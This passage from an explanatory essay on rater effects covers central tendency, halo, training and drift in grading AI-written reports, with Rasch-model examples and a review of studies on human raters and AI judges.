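| Correlation with the experts | Undefined | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error after correcting the average | 0.8 | 0 |

A does better on the first three measures but misses the only two reports that stand out. B identifies both and ranks all five reports correctly, but it grades too harshly. If a report needs a 4 to pass, B fails three reports that the experts would pass, while A passes all five, including the bad one. Adding a point to each of B's grades corrects them all. A severity correction would not change A's grades, because their average is already right.

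Squaring the errors before averaging them would favour B, with 1.0 against A's 1.6, because it penalises A's two-point misses more heavily. But the result depends on the mix of reports. With 90 reports that deserve a 4, five that deserve a 2 and five that deserve a 6, A's mean absolute error falls to 0.2 and its mean squared error to 0.4, while both of B's stay at 1.0. An experiment with mostly ordinary reports can therefore favour an overseer who doesn't read them.

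### Thresholds for each rater

To look for central tendency, we let each rater $j$ have their own thresholds instead of shared ones:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_{jk}.$$

Take a scale with three grades and a rater whose two thresholds are $-t$ and $+t$, so that a larger $t$ means wider spacing. Write $\eta$ for $\theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j$, the quality of the report after we subtract the criterion's difficulty and the rater's severity. Calculated as in the earlier four-grade example, the weights are 1 for grade 1, $e^{\eta+t}$ for grade 2 and $e^{(\eta+t)+(\eta-t)} = e^{2\eta}$ for grade 3. The probability of the middle grade is

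$$P(2) = \frac{e^{\eta+t}}{1 + e^{\eta+t} + e^{2\eta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}\,(e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta})}.$$

As $t$ grows, $e^{-t}$ shrinks towards 0 and the probability of the middle grade rises towards 1, whatever the quality of the report.

| $t$ | Middle grade for an average report ($\eta = 0$) | Middle grade for a good report ($\eta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .33 | .12 |
| 1 | .58 | .27 |
| 2 | .79 | .50 |
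| 3 | .91 | .73 |

A large standard deviation of a rater's thresholds therefore indicates central tendency, and a small one indicates extremity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this index correctly, but in one sentence they mistakenly write that raters who avoid the high and low grades have thresholds close together.

Rater 10 in their study stood out on this index, with very large standard deviations for many of the systems. Rater 10 was also one of the severe raters. On a panel that mostly gave 7s, a rater reluctant to give the top grade would look both severe and central, so the two findings may reflect the same habit. Many of the estimates also came from small samples.

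Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior* recommends running the analysis twice, first with one scale for all raters and then with a separate scale for each, and looking for raters whose middle grades are unusually probable.

### Which statistics find central raters?

Estimating every threshold for every rater takes a lot of data. Jin and Wang's 2018 model adds only one number per rater, a weight $\omega_j$ that multiplies the shared thresholds. A weight of 2 doubles the distance between a rater's thresholds, and a weight of 0.5 halves it.

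Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, used this model to simulate raters with known central tendency and checked how well four statistics recovered it. Three of these were the standard deviation of the thresholds, the standard deviation of the grades a rater gave, and infit, which compares the size of a rater's residuals with the size the model predicts.

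The fourth was the correlation between a rater's residuals and the expected grades. If we use the experts' grades as the expected grades, Overseer A's residuals are +2, 0, 0, 0 and −2. They are positive for the bad report and negative for the good one, so the correlation is −1.

The simulations had 25 raters, with weights from 0.17 to 3.69, and a five-grade scale. Two raters graded each performance, in a chain that linked Rater 1 to Rater 2, Rater 2 to Rater 3 and so on. The first simulation used 500 or 1,000 examinees and two, three or four criteria of fairly similar difficulty. The second used 1,000 examinees and four criteria, two easy and two hard, with a gap of 2, 3 or 4 logits between them. Jin and Eckes generated 100 data sets for each condition. The table shows the average correlation between each statistic and the true weights.

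| Statistic | Similar criteria | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infit | −.81 to −.90 | −.71 | −.04 | +.60 |
| Residuals with expected grades | −.87 to −.95 | −.98 | −.98 | −.98 |
| Spread of thresholds | .83 to .98 | .98 | .98 | .98 |
| Spread of grades | −.84 to −.90 | −.93 | −.95 | −.96 |

Infit detected central tendency when the criteria were similar in difficulty, failed when the gap in difficulty was 3 logits, and gave the opposite result when it was 4. If all the criteria are about equally hard, most expected grades are near the middle, so a rater who always gives middle grades looks too predictable. If some criteria are easy and others hard, the expected grades are farther from the middle, and the same rater's grades differ from them by a lot. The rater with the strongest central tendency had an average infit of 0.90 with the smallest gap and 1.45 with the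 largest.

This could easily happen with AI-written reports. If nearly all of them are clear but few have accurate sources, an overseer who gives every criterion a 5 may have high infit and look erratic. Winsteps still describes low infit as the usual sign of central tendency, but that sign is reliable only when the criteria are similar in difficulty.

Jin and Eckes found the same weakness in real grades from the TestDaF speaking test, where 31 raters used a four-grade scale for some tasks and a three-grade scale for others. A rater's habits should carry over from one scale to the other, but raters' infit values on the two scales correlated at only .09. The correlation was .36 for the residual statistic, .57 for the spread of thresholds and .76 for the spread of grades. The last correlation may be inflated because raters heard the same examinees on both scales, so a rater with a varied group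 would have widely spread grades on both.

Jin and Eckes created their central raters by stretching thresholds, which also gave the spread of thresholds an advantage in their simulations. But a separate simulation study, *Detecting Rater Centrality Effect Using Simulation Methods and Rasch Measurement Analysis*, also found that fit statistics were poor at telling central raters from normal ones, and it too recommends the correlation between residuals and expected grades.

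The simulated raters each gave between 80 and 320 grades. An overseer who grades a dozen reports on four criteria gives only 48, which is probably too few to estimate the overseer's thresholds well. If all the overseers have graded the same reports, it is simpler to compare the spread of their grades, which needs no model.

Central tendency can also change how examinees rank. In earlier work that Jin and Eckes summarise, adding the centrality weight to the model moved examinees by an average of about five places in the ranking for writing and three for speaking. *A new item response theory model for rater centrality* (2022) reports that, in its own simulations, ignoring central tendency led to poor ability estimates and made the scores look less reliable than they were.

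### Harsh only at the pass mark

A single centrality weight stretches or shrinks all the thresholds together. Some raters may instead be harsh at one step, for example because they know where the pass mark is and hesitate to give a passing grade. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* (2026) proposes a Rasch model in which a rater's severity can differ from one grade to the next.

Suppose a scale runs from 1 to 4 with a pass mark of 3, and the usual thresholds are −2, 0 and 2. A report of quality 0 then has a .50 chance of passing with an average rater on a criterion of average difficulty. A rater with thresholds of −2.5, 1 and 1.5 has the same overall severity, because the thresholds still average 0, but the report's chance of passing drops to .29.

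In the study's simulated and real data, differences of this kind affected both the distribution of grades and the pass-or-fail decisions. Ignoring them also biased the estimates of overall severity. The new model fitted a set of essay ratings better than the usual one, which is to be expected of a more flexible model unless the comparison penalises the extra parameters.

### Thirty-three AI judges and one nine-point scale

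Some language models rate much like Overseers A and B. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared AI judges with American workers who had rated AI-written responses to tasks from their own occupations. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant that a manager could use the response without edits. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 configurations, each a model with a particular prompt and settings, on 4,501 ratings.

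All 33 did better than chance at ordering pairs of responses, and 25 agreed with the workers at least 60% of the time, counting each tie as half an agreement. This level of agreement is useful but modest. The best reached 65.8%, and a simple statistical model trained on the words in the responses reached 64.3%.

The workers rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, and its grades averaged 3.23 points below the workers'. It ordered pairs about as well (59.5%) as a fine-tuned Qwen model (59.6%) whose average grade was 4.4 points higher. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rate because it gave nearly every response an 8. It ranked one response above the other in only 5.1% of pairs, which made it the judge most like Overseer A, although its usual grade was high instead of in the middle of the scale.

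A judge can get the average right and still grade poorly. GPT-OSS-120B's grades were only 0.12 points above the workers' on average, but they were less spread out and clustered near the pass mark, so it accepted 78.4% of the responses. Only one worker rated each response, so a disagreement over a single response may be the worker's error. Random errors like these would not explain an average gap of three points, though the workers as a group may have been too generous.

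### What rescaling can repair

Rescaling can correct severity by shifting all of a rater's grades, and can correct some central tendency by stretching them. Suppose Overseer C gives the five reports 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Doubling each grade's distance from 4 gives 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6, which are the experts' grades. This also doubles C's random errors, and choosing how far to stretch the grades requires expert grades for some very good and very bad reports.

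Rescaling doesn't work for Overseer A, because two reports that received the same grade will still have the same grade after rescaling. To tell them apart, the researcher would need to collect new information, perhaps by asking A which report is better.

Asking for comparisons can lose information too. Lyu and Thompson switched one fine-tuned model from grading responses one at a time to grading about five together, with worked examples in the prompt. Its accuracy at ordering pairs rose from 59.6% to 65.8%, but the correlation between its average grades for whole occupations and the workers' averages fell from .25 to .09. The grades now mainly reflected a response's rank within its group, which doesn't show whether the whole group is good or bad. However, the occupational averages were unreliable, and the decline was clear only in two closely related versions of this model.

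Lyu and Thompson also used the workers' ratings to recalibrate the judges. This removed almost all the bias in the average grade, but the recalibrated grades explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of that variation is noise that no judge could predict. The acceptance rate estimated by counting recalibrated grades of 7 or more was still typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Recalibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less, but so did using the workers' own acceptance rate as the prediction for every response, which requires no AI judge.

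## Halo: when one impression affects every criterion

A rater can use the whole scale, giving some reports 3s and others 9s, and still fail to tell one criterion from another. If each report gets nearly the same grade for accuracy, reasoning, sourcing and clarity, the cause may be *true halo*, which occurs because good work is often good on several criteria at once. A writer who checks sources carefully may also argue well, for example. The cause may also be *illusory halo*, in which the rater lets one impression influence grades that should not depend on it.

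Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, describe three ways halo can arise. The rater may form a general impression and grade every criterion by it. One conspicuous feature, such as neat handwriting, may dominate the grading. Or the rater may not understand how the criteria differ, perhaps because of fatigue or unfamiliar guidelines. With long AI-written reports, the second is an obvious worry, because a rater can see fluent prose on the first page but will find a false citation only by looking it up.

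### What halo does to four grades

In an invented example, Report P is fluent but unreliable, and Report Q is clumsy but accurate. An overseer influenced by halo moves each report's grades on the other criteria halfway towards its grade for clarity.

| Report | Accuracy | Reasoning | Sourcing | Clarity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, without halo | 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5.0 |
| P, with halo | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7.0 |
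| Q, without halo | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Q, with halo | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.25 |

Report P deserves a 3 for accuracy and report Q an 8, but both get a 6, and P overtakes Q overall. Correcting for the rater's severity would not help, because it would move both scores in the same direction.

Averaging several grades normally reduces error, because grades that are too high partly cancel grades that are too low. With halo, the grades tend to be too high or too low together. If the errors in $k$ grades have an average correlation of $r$, their mean is only as precise as the mean of $k / (1 + (k-1)r)$ independent grades. The table shows this for four criteria. The last column gives Cronbach's alpha for a set of reports that are all equally good, so every difference between their grades is error.

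| Correlation between errors | Independent grades the four are worth | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| .3 | 2.1 | .63 |
| .6 | 1.4 | .86 |
| .9 | 1.1 | .97 |

When scores on four criteria correlate at .9, the four provide little more information than one, yet Cronbach's alpha looks excellent. *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment* describes the extreme case, in which a rater judges only the first performance and repeats that grade for the rest.

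### Correlation and spread

The simplest check is to correlate a rater's grades on different criteria. Suppose the correct grades on two criteria each have a variance of 1 and correlate at $\rho$. The rater adds the same impression to both, with variance $v$ and no relation to real quality. Ignoring other errors, the correlation between the grades is

$$r = \frac{\rho + v}{1 + v}.$$

We can't tell from a correlation of .60 alone whether the halo is all true ($\rho = .6$, $v = 0$), all illusory ($\rho = 0$, $v = 1.5$) or a mixture (for example, $\rho = .2$, $v = 1$).

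In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had former management consultants grade 210 AI-written reports on five criteria, including data integrity, analytical rigour and format. Only one expert graded each report from scratch, so any correlation between the five grades could come from either kind of halo. The benchmark also has about 15 pass-or-fail checks per task, so researchers could compare reports that passed the same share of the factual checks. If the better-formatted reports still got higher grades for data integrity, illusory halo would be the more likely explanation.

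*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports an alpha of .98 for ratings of ten AI platforms on nine criteria. The paper attributes this to halo and concludes that the rubric measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine". This may be right, but ten platforms is a small sample, and companies with more money may have built platforms that were better on every criterion, which would also produce a high alpha.

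To separate the two kinds of halo, we need to estimate $\rho$ from grades where a different rater scored each criterion. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, collected such grades for 2,000 student essays. Four groups of 40 raters each graded one criterion: development of ideas, organization, voice or language conventions. Raters in a fifth group graded all four. The correlations between criteria averaged .54 with separate raters and .67 when the same raters graded everything. The raters who graded all four criteria also agreed less with each other on each criterion. Noisier grades usually correlate less, so the difference of .13 may understate the halo. The groups were not random samples of raters, though they had similar agreement rates.

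Raters who each grade a different criterion may still share an impression of an essay. When Lai and colleagues modelled grades given this way, they found a common factor across the four criteria. It correlated at .91 with the common factor among raters who graded all four criteria. This shared factor could be real writing ability, or an impression that the same essay makes on everyone.

Another check is the spread of a rater's grades within one report. *Beyond reliability* uses it to see whether raters can spot good behaviour in a poor performance, and notes that there is no standard way to calculate halo. In the example above, halo halves the standard deviation of P's four grades, from 2.4 to 1.2. The method assumes that the report's quality is uneven, since a report that is equally good throughout also has a small spread, as does any report graded by someone with central tendency. A large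 spread can also mislead, because a rater who always gives sourcing three points less than clarity has a wide spread even though the sourcing grade adds no information.

### Correlations between residuals

If several raters grade each report, we can use the Rasch model to remove what the criteria have in common. *LLM Judges as Raters* then correlates the standardized residuals for every pair of criteria and averages the results. A positive average means that a rater who grades a report higher than the model predicts on one criterion tends to do so on the others too.

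This assumes that a single number for quality captures everything the criteria really share. If an invented citation lowers both accuracy and sourcing, the residuals for those two criteria will correlate even without halo. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found this kind of overlap in rubric verdicts on AI output. Among pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, the share that remained redundant after accounting for quality was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the chance rate. The remedy for such overlap is to rewrite the criteria.

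The test also misses halo that all raters share. If everyone admires the prose of Report P, the model estimates a higher quality for P, and the residuals stay small.

The test fails completely when each report has only one rater, so it would be useless for the consulting reports. The usual estimate of quality makes a report's expected total equal its actual total, so the report's four residuals always add up to zero. Their average correlation is then about −.33, however strong the halo.

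Many studies use fit statistics instead. As with central tendency, halo can lower or raise infit, depending on how much the criteria differ in difficulty. *Evaluating halo effect in performance assessments* warns that the recommended cutoffs come from simulations and may not apply elsewhere. In Engelhard's study of 15 highly trained raters, two appeared to grade holistically, giving similar grades on every criterion. *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment* found signs of halo in one of five experienced raters.

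### A model that sorts raters into two classes

Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater’s illusory halo effects*, added a halo parameter $x_j$ to the many-facet model. It is 1 if rater $j$ shows illusory halo and 0 otherwise:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - (1-x_j)(\beta_i + \tau_{ik}) - x_j\,\tau^*_k.$$

For a normal rater, each criterion $i$ has its own difficulty $\beta_i$ and thresholds $\tau_{ik}$. For a halo rater, all the criteria merge into one general criterion with a difficulty of 0 and thresholds $\tau^*_k$. The software estimates the probability that each rater belongs to the halo class.

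For example, suppose a report of quality 1 is graded on the earlier four-grade scale, with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2. Clarity is easy (difficulty −2) and sourcing is hard (difficulty 2). A normal rater of average severity would give the report average grades of 3.7 for clarity and 2.0 for sourcing, while a halo rater would average 3.0 on both. If the two criteria were equally hard, the model would predict the same grades from both raters, so the grades could not be used to tell them apart.

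Jin and Chiu tested the model on simulated raters, some with halo and some without. The raters had some performances in common, which linked them to one scale. Jin and Chiu classified a rater as having halo if the estimate of $x_j$ exceeded .5. According to Eckes and Jin, this rule classified over 99% of raters correctly, and when no rater had halo, the model estimated severity and difficulty as well as the plain Rasch model did. Accuracy depended on having enough performances per rater and improved with more criteria. Ignoring halo biased the estimates of rater severity and criterion difficulty, but not the estimates for the people being assessed.

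The results with real grades were much less clear. Eckes and Jin applied the model to two groups of raters. The first was the 18 TestDaF raters from 2001, who used three criteria. The second was 12 raters from a later study, who each graded about 30 essays on nine criteria. In the first group, only Rater 06 had an estimate above .5 (.74), and its standard error (.44) was too large to support a conclusion. In the second, three raters had estimates of .95 or higher with small standard errors. But the halo model fitted neither data set better than the plain model, and examinees' ranks differed between the two models by only about one place on average. Eckes and Jin suggest that small workloads and criteria of similar difficulty may have made halo hard to detect.

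They also dispute a 1993 conclusion by Murphy and colleagues that true and illusory halo are impossible to separate in most field settings. The new model does separate two classes of rater, but it defines halo narrowly. A rater who lets good prose raise the accuracy grade could pass as normal if they still grade sourcing lower than clarity on average. The halo class could also include someone who judges every criterion separately but finds them all equally hard. The 99% accuracy probably applies only to raters who match the definition. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) extends this work by adding the time raters spend, which could help identify those who skim.

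### The order of the criteria

The layout of a grading form may also affect halo. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, Kim (2020) had 11 newly trained raters grade 30 essays by learners of English three times, at least a week apart. The form showed one criterion at a time, and raters could not go back. The criteria appeared in the standard order (content, organization, vocabulary and language use), in reverse order, or in a random order.

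| Order | Separation index | Average correlation between criteria | Variance within an essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.68 | .76 | 0.66 |
| Reverse | 4.36 | .79 | 0.56 |
| Random | 6.44 | .74 | 0.59 |

The separation index is the number of difficulty levels that the data can distinguish among the criteria, so a higher value suggests less halo. Kim concludes that random order reduced halo in the group. The correlations slightly support this, but the variance within essays suggests that the standard order had the least halo.

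The evidence is clearer that the order of the criteria changed the grades themselves. On a seven-point scale, organization averaged 3.47 and 3.49 in the two fixed orders but 3.26 in the random one. Kim's explanation is that both fixed orders put similar criteria next to each other, so the impression from one grade could carry over to the next. Separating accuracy and sourcing on a form for grading AI-written reports might therefore help. Two of the 11 raters showed signs of halo in all three orders, so reordering the criteria will not remove halo from every rater's grades.

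### Remedies and their costs

Kim's four expert raters graded all the essays on one criterion, waited at least a week, and then graded the next criterion with the essays in a new order. Their grades on different criteria correlated at .23 to .61, compared with .60 to .90 for the novices, who graded in the standard order. Expertise may explain some of this difference. The method is practical for short essays, but if a report takes an hour to read, four passes take four hours. Repeated grading is much cheaper with language models, and using a separate call for each criterion halved halo in a test in *LLM Judges as Raters*.

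Another option is to have a different rater grade each criterion. This takes as much reading time as four passes, but the raters can work in parallel and each can be a specialist. But if only one person ever grades sourcing, low grades may mean either that the criterion is hard or that the rater is severe. Rotating the criteria among raters from report to report solves this, but then the raters are no longer specialists.

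Randomizing the order of the criteria takes almost no effort with an online form. It stops the same criterion from always coming first, but the rater still reads the report once and forms one impression, so the benefit is probably small.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* proposes separate evidence for each criterion but does not test the idea. For accuracy, a rater could list ten claims and the result of checking each. This takes time, and a rater who has already decided on a grade can look for passages that justify it. Choosing the claims at random before anyone reads the report would prevent that. Another option is to train the raters.

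### What splitting the criteria can lose

Some researchers doubt that halo does much harm. Kim cites a meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer in which halo was only weakly related to rating accuracy. If the aim is to rank work by overall quality, a strong general impression can make the ranking more reliable. Lai and colleagues found that even with separate raters, the four criteria measured at most two distinguishable things, conventions and everything else, and these two correlated at .85. Paying four raters to grade each essay would have added little information.

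This defence works only when the general impression is a good guide to quality, as it often is in school essays. But an AI system can write fluently about things it has got wrong, and in the example of P and Q, halo reversed the ranking.

A more serious objection is that someone has to judge how the parts fit together. Asthana and colleagues describe a task in which one miscalculated revenue figure would lead a company to commit about €4.5 billion of investment on a faulty basis. Suppose four specialists grade such a report. The accuracy rater finds one wrong number among forty and gives a 9. The reasoning rater takes the numbers as given and gives a 9, as do the other two. The average is 9, but the recommendation is wrong, and a single expert who followed the figure through to the conclusion might have given the report a 2.

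Asthana and colleagues' scoring rule deals with part of this problem by rejecting any report with a zero on any criterion. That helps only if the accuracy rater recognises how much depends on the error. An overall grade would cover such cases, but a rater who gives it first may then fit the separate grades to it, and one who gives it last may just average them. It is safer for another rater to give the overall grade after reading the whole report, without seeing the separate grades.

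## Rater training, calibration sessions and drift

Training tries to change a rater's habits, whereas a severity correction, or a separate rater for each criterion, limits their effect on scores. Large testing organisations have made training a routine with fixed rules, many of which depend on having thousands of short essays to grade.

### From benchmark papers to dismissal

The scoring rules for the Massachusetts school tests (MCAS, 2018) give figures for the routine that McClellan describes. Before scoring starts, staff read a sample of real answers and pick 12 or 13 that illustrate the score levels. State officials meet to settle the score of each one. Scorers refer to these *benchmark papers* throughout scoring. McCaffrey and colleagues advise including different styles of answer at each level, along with some answers that are hard to score.

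After a trainer explains the benchmark papers, the scorers grade 4 to 12 practice papers. Some of these are chosen because they are hard to grade, such as an answer that is very good in one respect and very poor in another.

Scorers then take a qualifying test of ten papers. To pass, they must match the official score on 70% of them and come within one point on 90%. They get two attempts, with retraining in between. For the American national assessment, NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) requires 90% exact agreement on two-point questions, 80% on three-point questions and 70% on longer scales.

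The test has only ten papers. The table shows how often scorers would match at least seven of the ten official scores if we treat the papers as independent and ignore the one-point rule and any benefit from retraining.

| Scorer's true rate of exact agreement | Passes one set | Passes at least one of two sets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | .17 | .31 |
| 60% | .38 | .62 |
| 70% | .65 | .88 |
| 80% | .88 | .99 |

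Most scorers with a true rate of 60% would pass, so the checks during live scoring matter a great deal. In Massachusetts, scorers receive ten unannounced pre-scored papers on the first full day. From the second day on, they grade five more each morning, and anyone who misses the exact score on two or more has to discuss them with a leader before starting work. Supervisors reread at least ten of each scorer's papers a day. A second scorer independently grades 10% of the papers in grades 3 to 8 and all of them in high school.

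If a scorer's record for the day falls below the 70% and 90% thresholds, the leaders void that day's scores and other scorers regrade the papers. A scorer can be retrained twice on a question, but after a third lapse they can no longer score it. These rules date from 2017. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), a computer now gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people check 10% of them.

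McCaffrey and colleagues describe two programmes that hide pre-scored papers, called *seeded papers*, in live work. One in 20 papers is seeded for an experienced team that scores every day, and one in ten for a team that scores once a year. In both programmes, an expert reviews any seeded paper on which too few raters match the official score and may remove it as too borderline, so the published accuracy rates come from the clearer cases.

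### Frame-of-reference training

The best-studied training method, *frame-of-reference training*, comes from research on how managers rate employees. It aims to give raters a shared idea of what each grade means on each criterion. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-minute version. The trainer reads out the definitions, gives examples of behaviour at different levels, and shows a practice video of someone who does well on some criteria and badly on others. The raters grade the video, write their grades on a whiteboard and discuss them. The trainer then gives the target grades and explains them.

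Gorman and colleagues pooled four studies with 471 students. They had randomly assigned 302 to this training and 169 to a control session of the same length that covered only the definitions and a general film about assessment. The students then rated two executives, one weak and one strong, on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference between the two executives accounted for 54.6% of the variance in the trained group's ratings, compared with 33.5% in the control group's.

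Most of the benefit of training came in grading the weak executive, whose overall grade averaged 2.67 from trained raters and 2.94 from untrained raters. The strong executive's averages were 3.86 and 3.93, respectively. On the five separate criteria, the trained group's average grades for the weak executive differed from the consensus of three experienced assessors by an average of 0.21 points, compared with 0.30 for the untrained group. For the strong executive, the gaps were 0.15 with training and 0.12 without (reading a misprinted expert grade of 73.7 as 3.7).

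The trained raters' grades for the strong executive were still much less scattered, so a typical trained rater's grade was closer to the experts' grades. But the average grade from a large trained panel would have been no more accurate than the average from a large untrained panel, because training had reduced the scatter but not the error the raters shared.

With only two videos, the results may depend on those particular executives. The control group also had no practice video, so practice alone may explain some of the gain. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) separated the effects of practice, feedback and instruction in *Rater training*. Repeated practice made raters more accurate, and feedback on the practice grades increased the effect. Instruction made raters agree more with each other, but it did not make them more accurate than a carefully matched control group.

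Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, reviewed more than four times as many studies as a 1994 meta-analysis. They confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though the size of the gain depends on how accuracy is measured. One of the largest gains was in *differential accuracy*, which is based on the correlation between a rater's grades and the expert grades on each criterion, so a rater's severity does not affect it.

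### Does training change severity?

Researchers often conclude that training makes raters more consistent but that they still differ in severity. *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) is often cited for this finding. Before and after training, eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters graded overlapping sets of essays, 60 in all, from an English placement exam at UCLA. Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be harsher and less consistent. Afterwards, the two groups were more alike and most raters were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

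The two groups of raters moved closer together in severity after training, which suggests that the training had an effect. This is uncertain, however, because all 16 raters received the training and also gained practice between the two rounds.

*Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* (2020) reports that raters were more consistent after training but differed more in severity. Part of this increase may come from the unit of measurement, because the size of a logit depends on how random the grades are. Suppose one rater passes reports above quality 5 and another passes reports above quality 6, each with some random variation, and the model puts them 1 logit apart. If training halves the random variation, the model will put them 2 logits apart, although neither has become stricter. The estimated differences in quality between reports will double too. A before-and-after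 comparison should therefore use fair averages, or compare the spread in severity with the spread in quality.

Individual feedback has produced mixed results. *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment* (Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues, 2007) studied raters who trained themselves online to grade undergraduates' academic writing, and found that some responded much more than others. *Re-training writing raters online* (Knoch, Read and von Randow, 2007) compared online with face-to-face retraining. In his Council of Europe chapter, Eckes cites both studies and an earlier one by Elder's group, and concludes that individual feedback doesn't seem to have a "sweeping effect".

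The most informative design is a randomised trial. In *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, Huang and Chen (2022) gave 93 first-time raters individual feedback twice, once or not at all. Two rounds helped raters maintain a reduction in severity differences, while one round helped them maintain an improvement in consistency. The reason for this difference isn't obvious, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that severity can respond to training.

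Training seems to reduce differences in severity between raters but seldom removes them, so complete agreement still looks out of reach. Eckes cites research in which these differences persisted in groups of raters for three years.

### Agree first or correct later?

McNamara would accept a harsh but consistent rater and correct the grades statistically, whereas the Massachusetts rules would exclude that rater. A rater who grades every paper in the qualifying test exactly one point too low fails with 0% exact agreement, although those errors are easy to correct. A rater passes with seven exact matches, two grades that are off by one point and one that is off by three, although nobody can predict which of their later grades will be wrong.

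McNamara's approach is convincing for a programme with hundreds of grades per rater and plenty of overlap, but it works less well for a panel of experts who each grade 15 long reports. In the earlier example with two raters, a correction based on a single shared report added more error than it removed. The correction also assumes that each expert stays equally harsh on every criterion and throughout the project. A small panel will probably gain more from discussing a few shared examples first, and can then correct for the remaining differences in harshness if there is enough overlap.

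Eckes warns that attempts to maximise agreement between raters can make grades less valid if raters settle for superficial features. For example, two raters who count the citations in a report will nearly always agree, but they will disagree more often if they check whether the sources support the claims, because some sources support a claim only partly. Training raters to agree, or rewarding them for it, can therefore encourage them to count citations instead of checking sources.

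A clearer rubric can have the same effect. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric whose top score required a "thorough and accurate explanation" and at least two details from the passage that clearly supported the argument. The revised version required the right concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement by up to 30%, reportedly without any loss of validity. But the revision dropped the words "thorough" and "accurate", so a student who names the concept and then explains it wrongly might get full marks. This may be rare in a short answer, but it is a real risk in a fluent AI-written report.

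### How standards move

A rater's standard can also change after training. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, simulated several kinds of drift and tested whether a Rasch analysis could detect them. The analysis worked well for moderate or larger changes in a rater's severity or use of middle grades. It was much worse at detecting raters who became more accurate with practice or less accurate through fatigue, and found them more than half the time only when the effect was very large. This limitation matters when grading long reports, which can tire raters.

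McCaffrey and colleagues describe a programme in which staff check for drift by mixing 2,000 answers from the previous three years into the current ones without telling the raters. Staff group the old answers by original score, from 1 to 5, and investigate any group whose new average differs from the original by more than 0.25 points.

This rule can raise false alarms at the ends of the scale. Suppose there has been no drift, but two raters give the same score only 70% of the time and otherwise differ by one point. Answers that originally got a 5, the top score, can only move down, so 30% of them will now get a 4. Their average falls to 4.7, which breaks the rule. Comparing the new scores with those a second rater gave the same answers at the time would be better.

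A real change in how raters score can be correct. McClellan gives the example of an answer calling Pluto a planet, which went from correct to incorrect. The same can happen within months to a report on a fast-moving subject. Center for Assessment notes that a statistical adjustment for drift usually aims only to make two groups of scores comparable, regardless of which group was more accurate. If last year's raters overlooked invented citations and this year's raters look them up, the adjustment would raise this year's grades to match last year's careless standard.

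### A panel of four experts

Suppose four experts have to grade 60 AI-written reports that each take two hours to read. A ten-report qualifying test would take each expert 20 hours, and seeding one report in 20 would give only three seeded reports in the whole project. It is also unclear who would set the official grades, since these experts are supposed to be the standard.

They could still grade four or five benchmark reports independently, compare their reasons and write down what they decide. At least one of these reports should be bad, because that is where Gorman and colleagues found the benefit of training. Later, each expert could regrade some reports to check for drift. If random error in a single grade has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change over $m$ regraded reports has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/m}$. That is 0.63 points for one expert with five reports, and 0.32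 for all four experts together with 20. The panel would therefore reliably notice a shared shift only if it were more than about 0.6 points. An expert may also recognise a report from a few weeks ago and remember the grade.

Grading the reports in random order is an easier way to protect against drift. If the panel grades one AI system's reports in the first week and another's in the third, any drift will look like a difference between the systems. Mixing the reports spreads the drift across both systems.

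Panels often discuss their disagreements, and agreement figures reported after discussion need careful reading. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (Attri, Attri and colleagues, 2025), three researchers graded AI-written summaries of product information and customer reviews, with 14 summaries for each of 50 products. They gave grades from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, was .70 after the first round and .86 after the second.

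In the second round, the raters discussed every pair of grades that differed by two or more points until the gap was one point or less, so alpha was almost certain to rise. Suppose two raters give a summary 5 for faithfulness, and the third gives it a 2 after finding an invented product feature. If the third rater persuades the others, the grades might become 3, 3 and 2. If the third rater gives in to the others, they might become 5, 5 and 4. Disagreement falls by the same amount in both cases, but the grades become more accurate only in the first.

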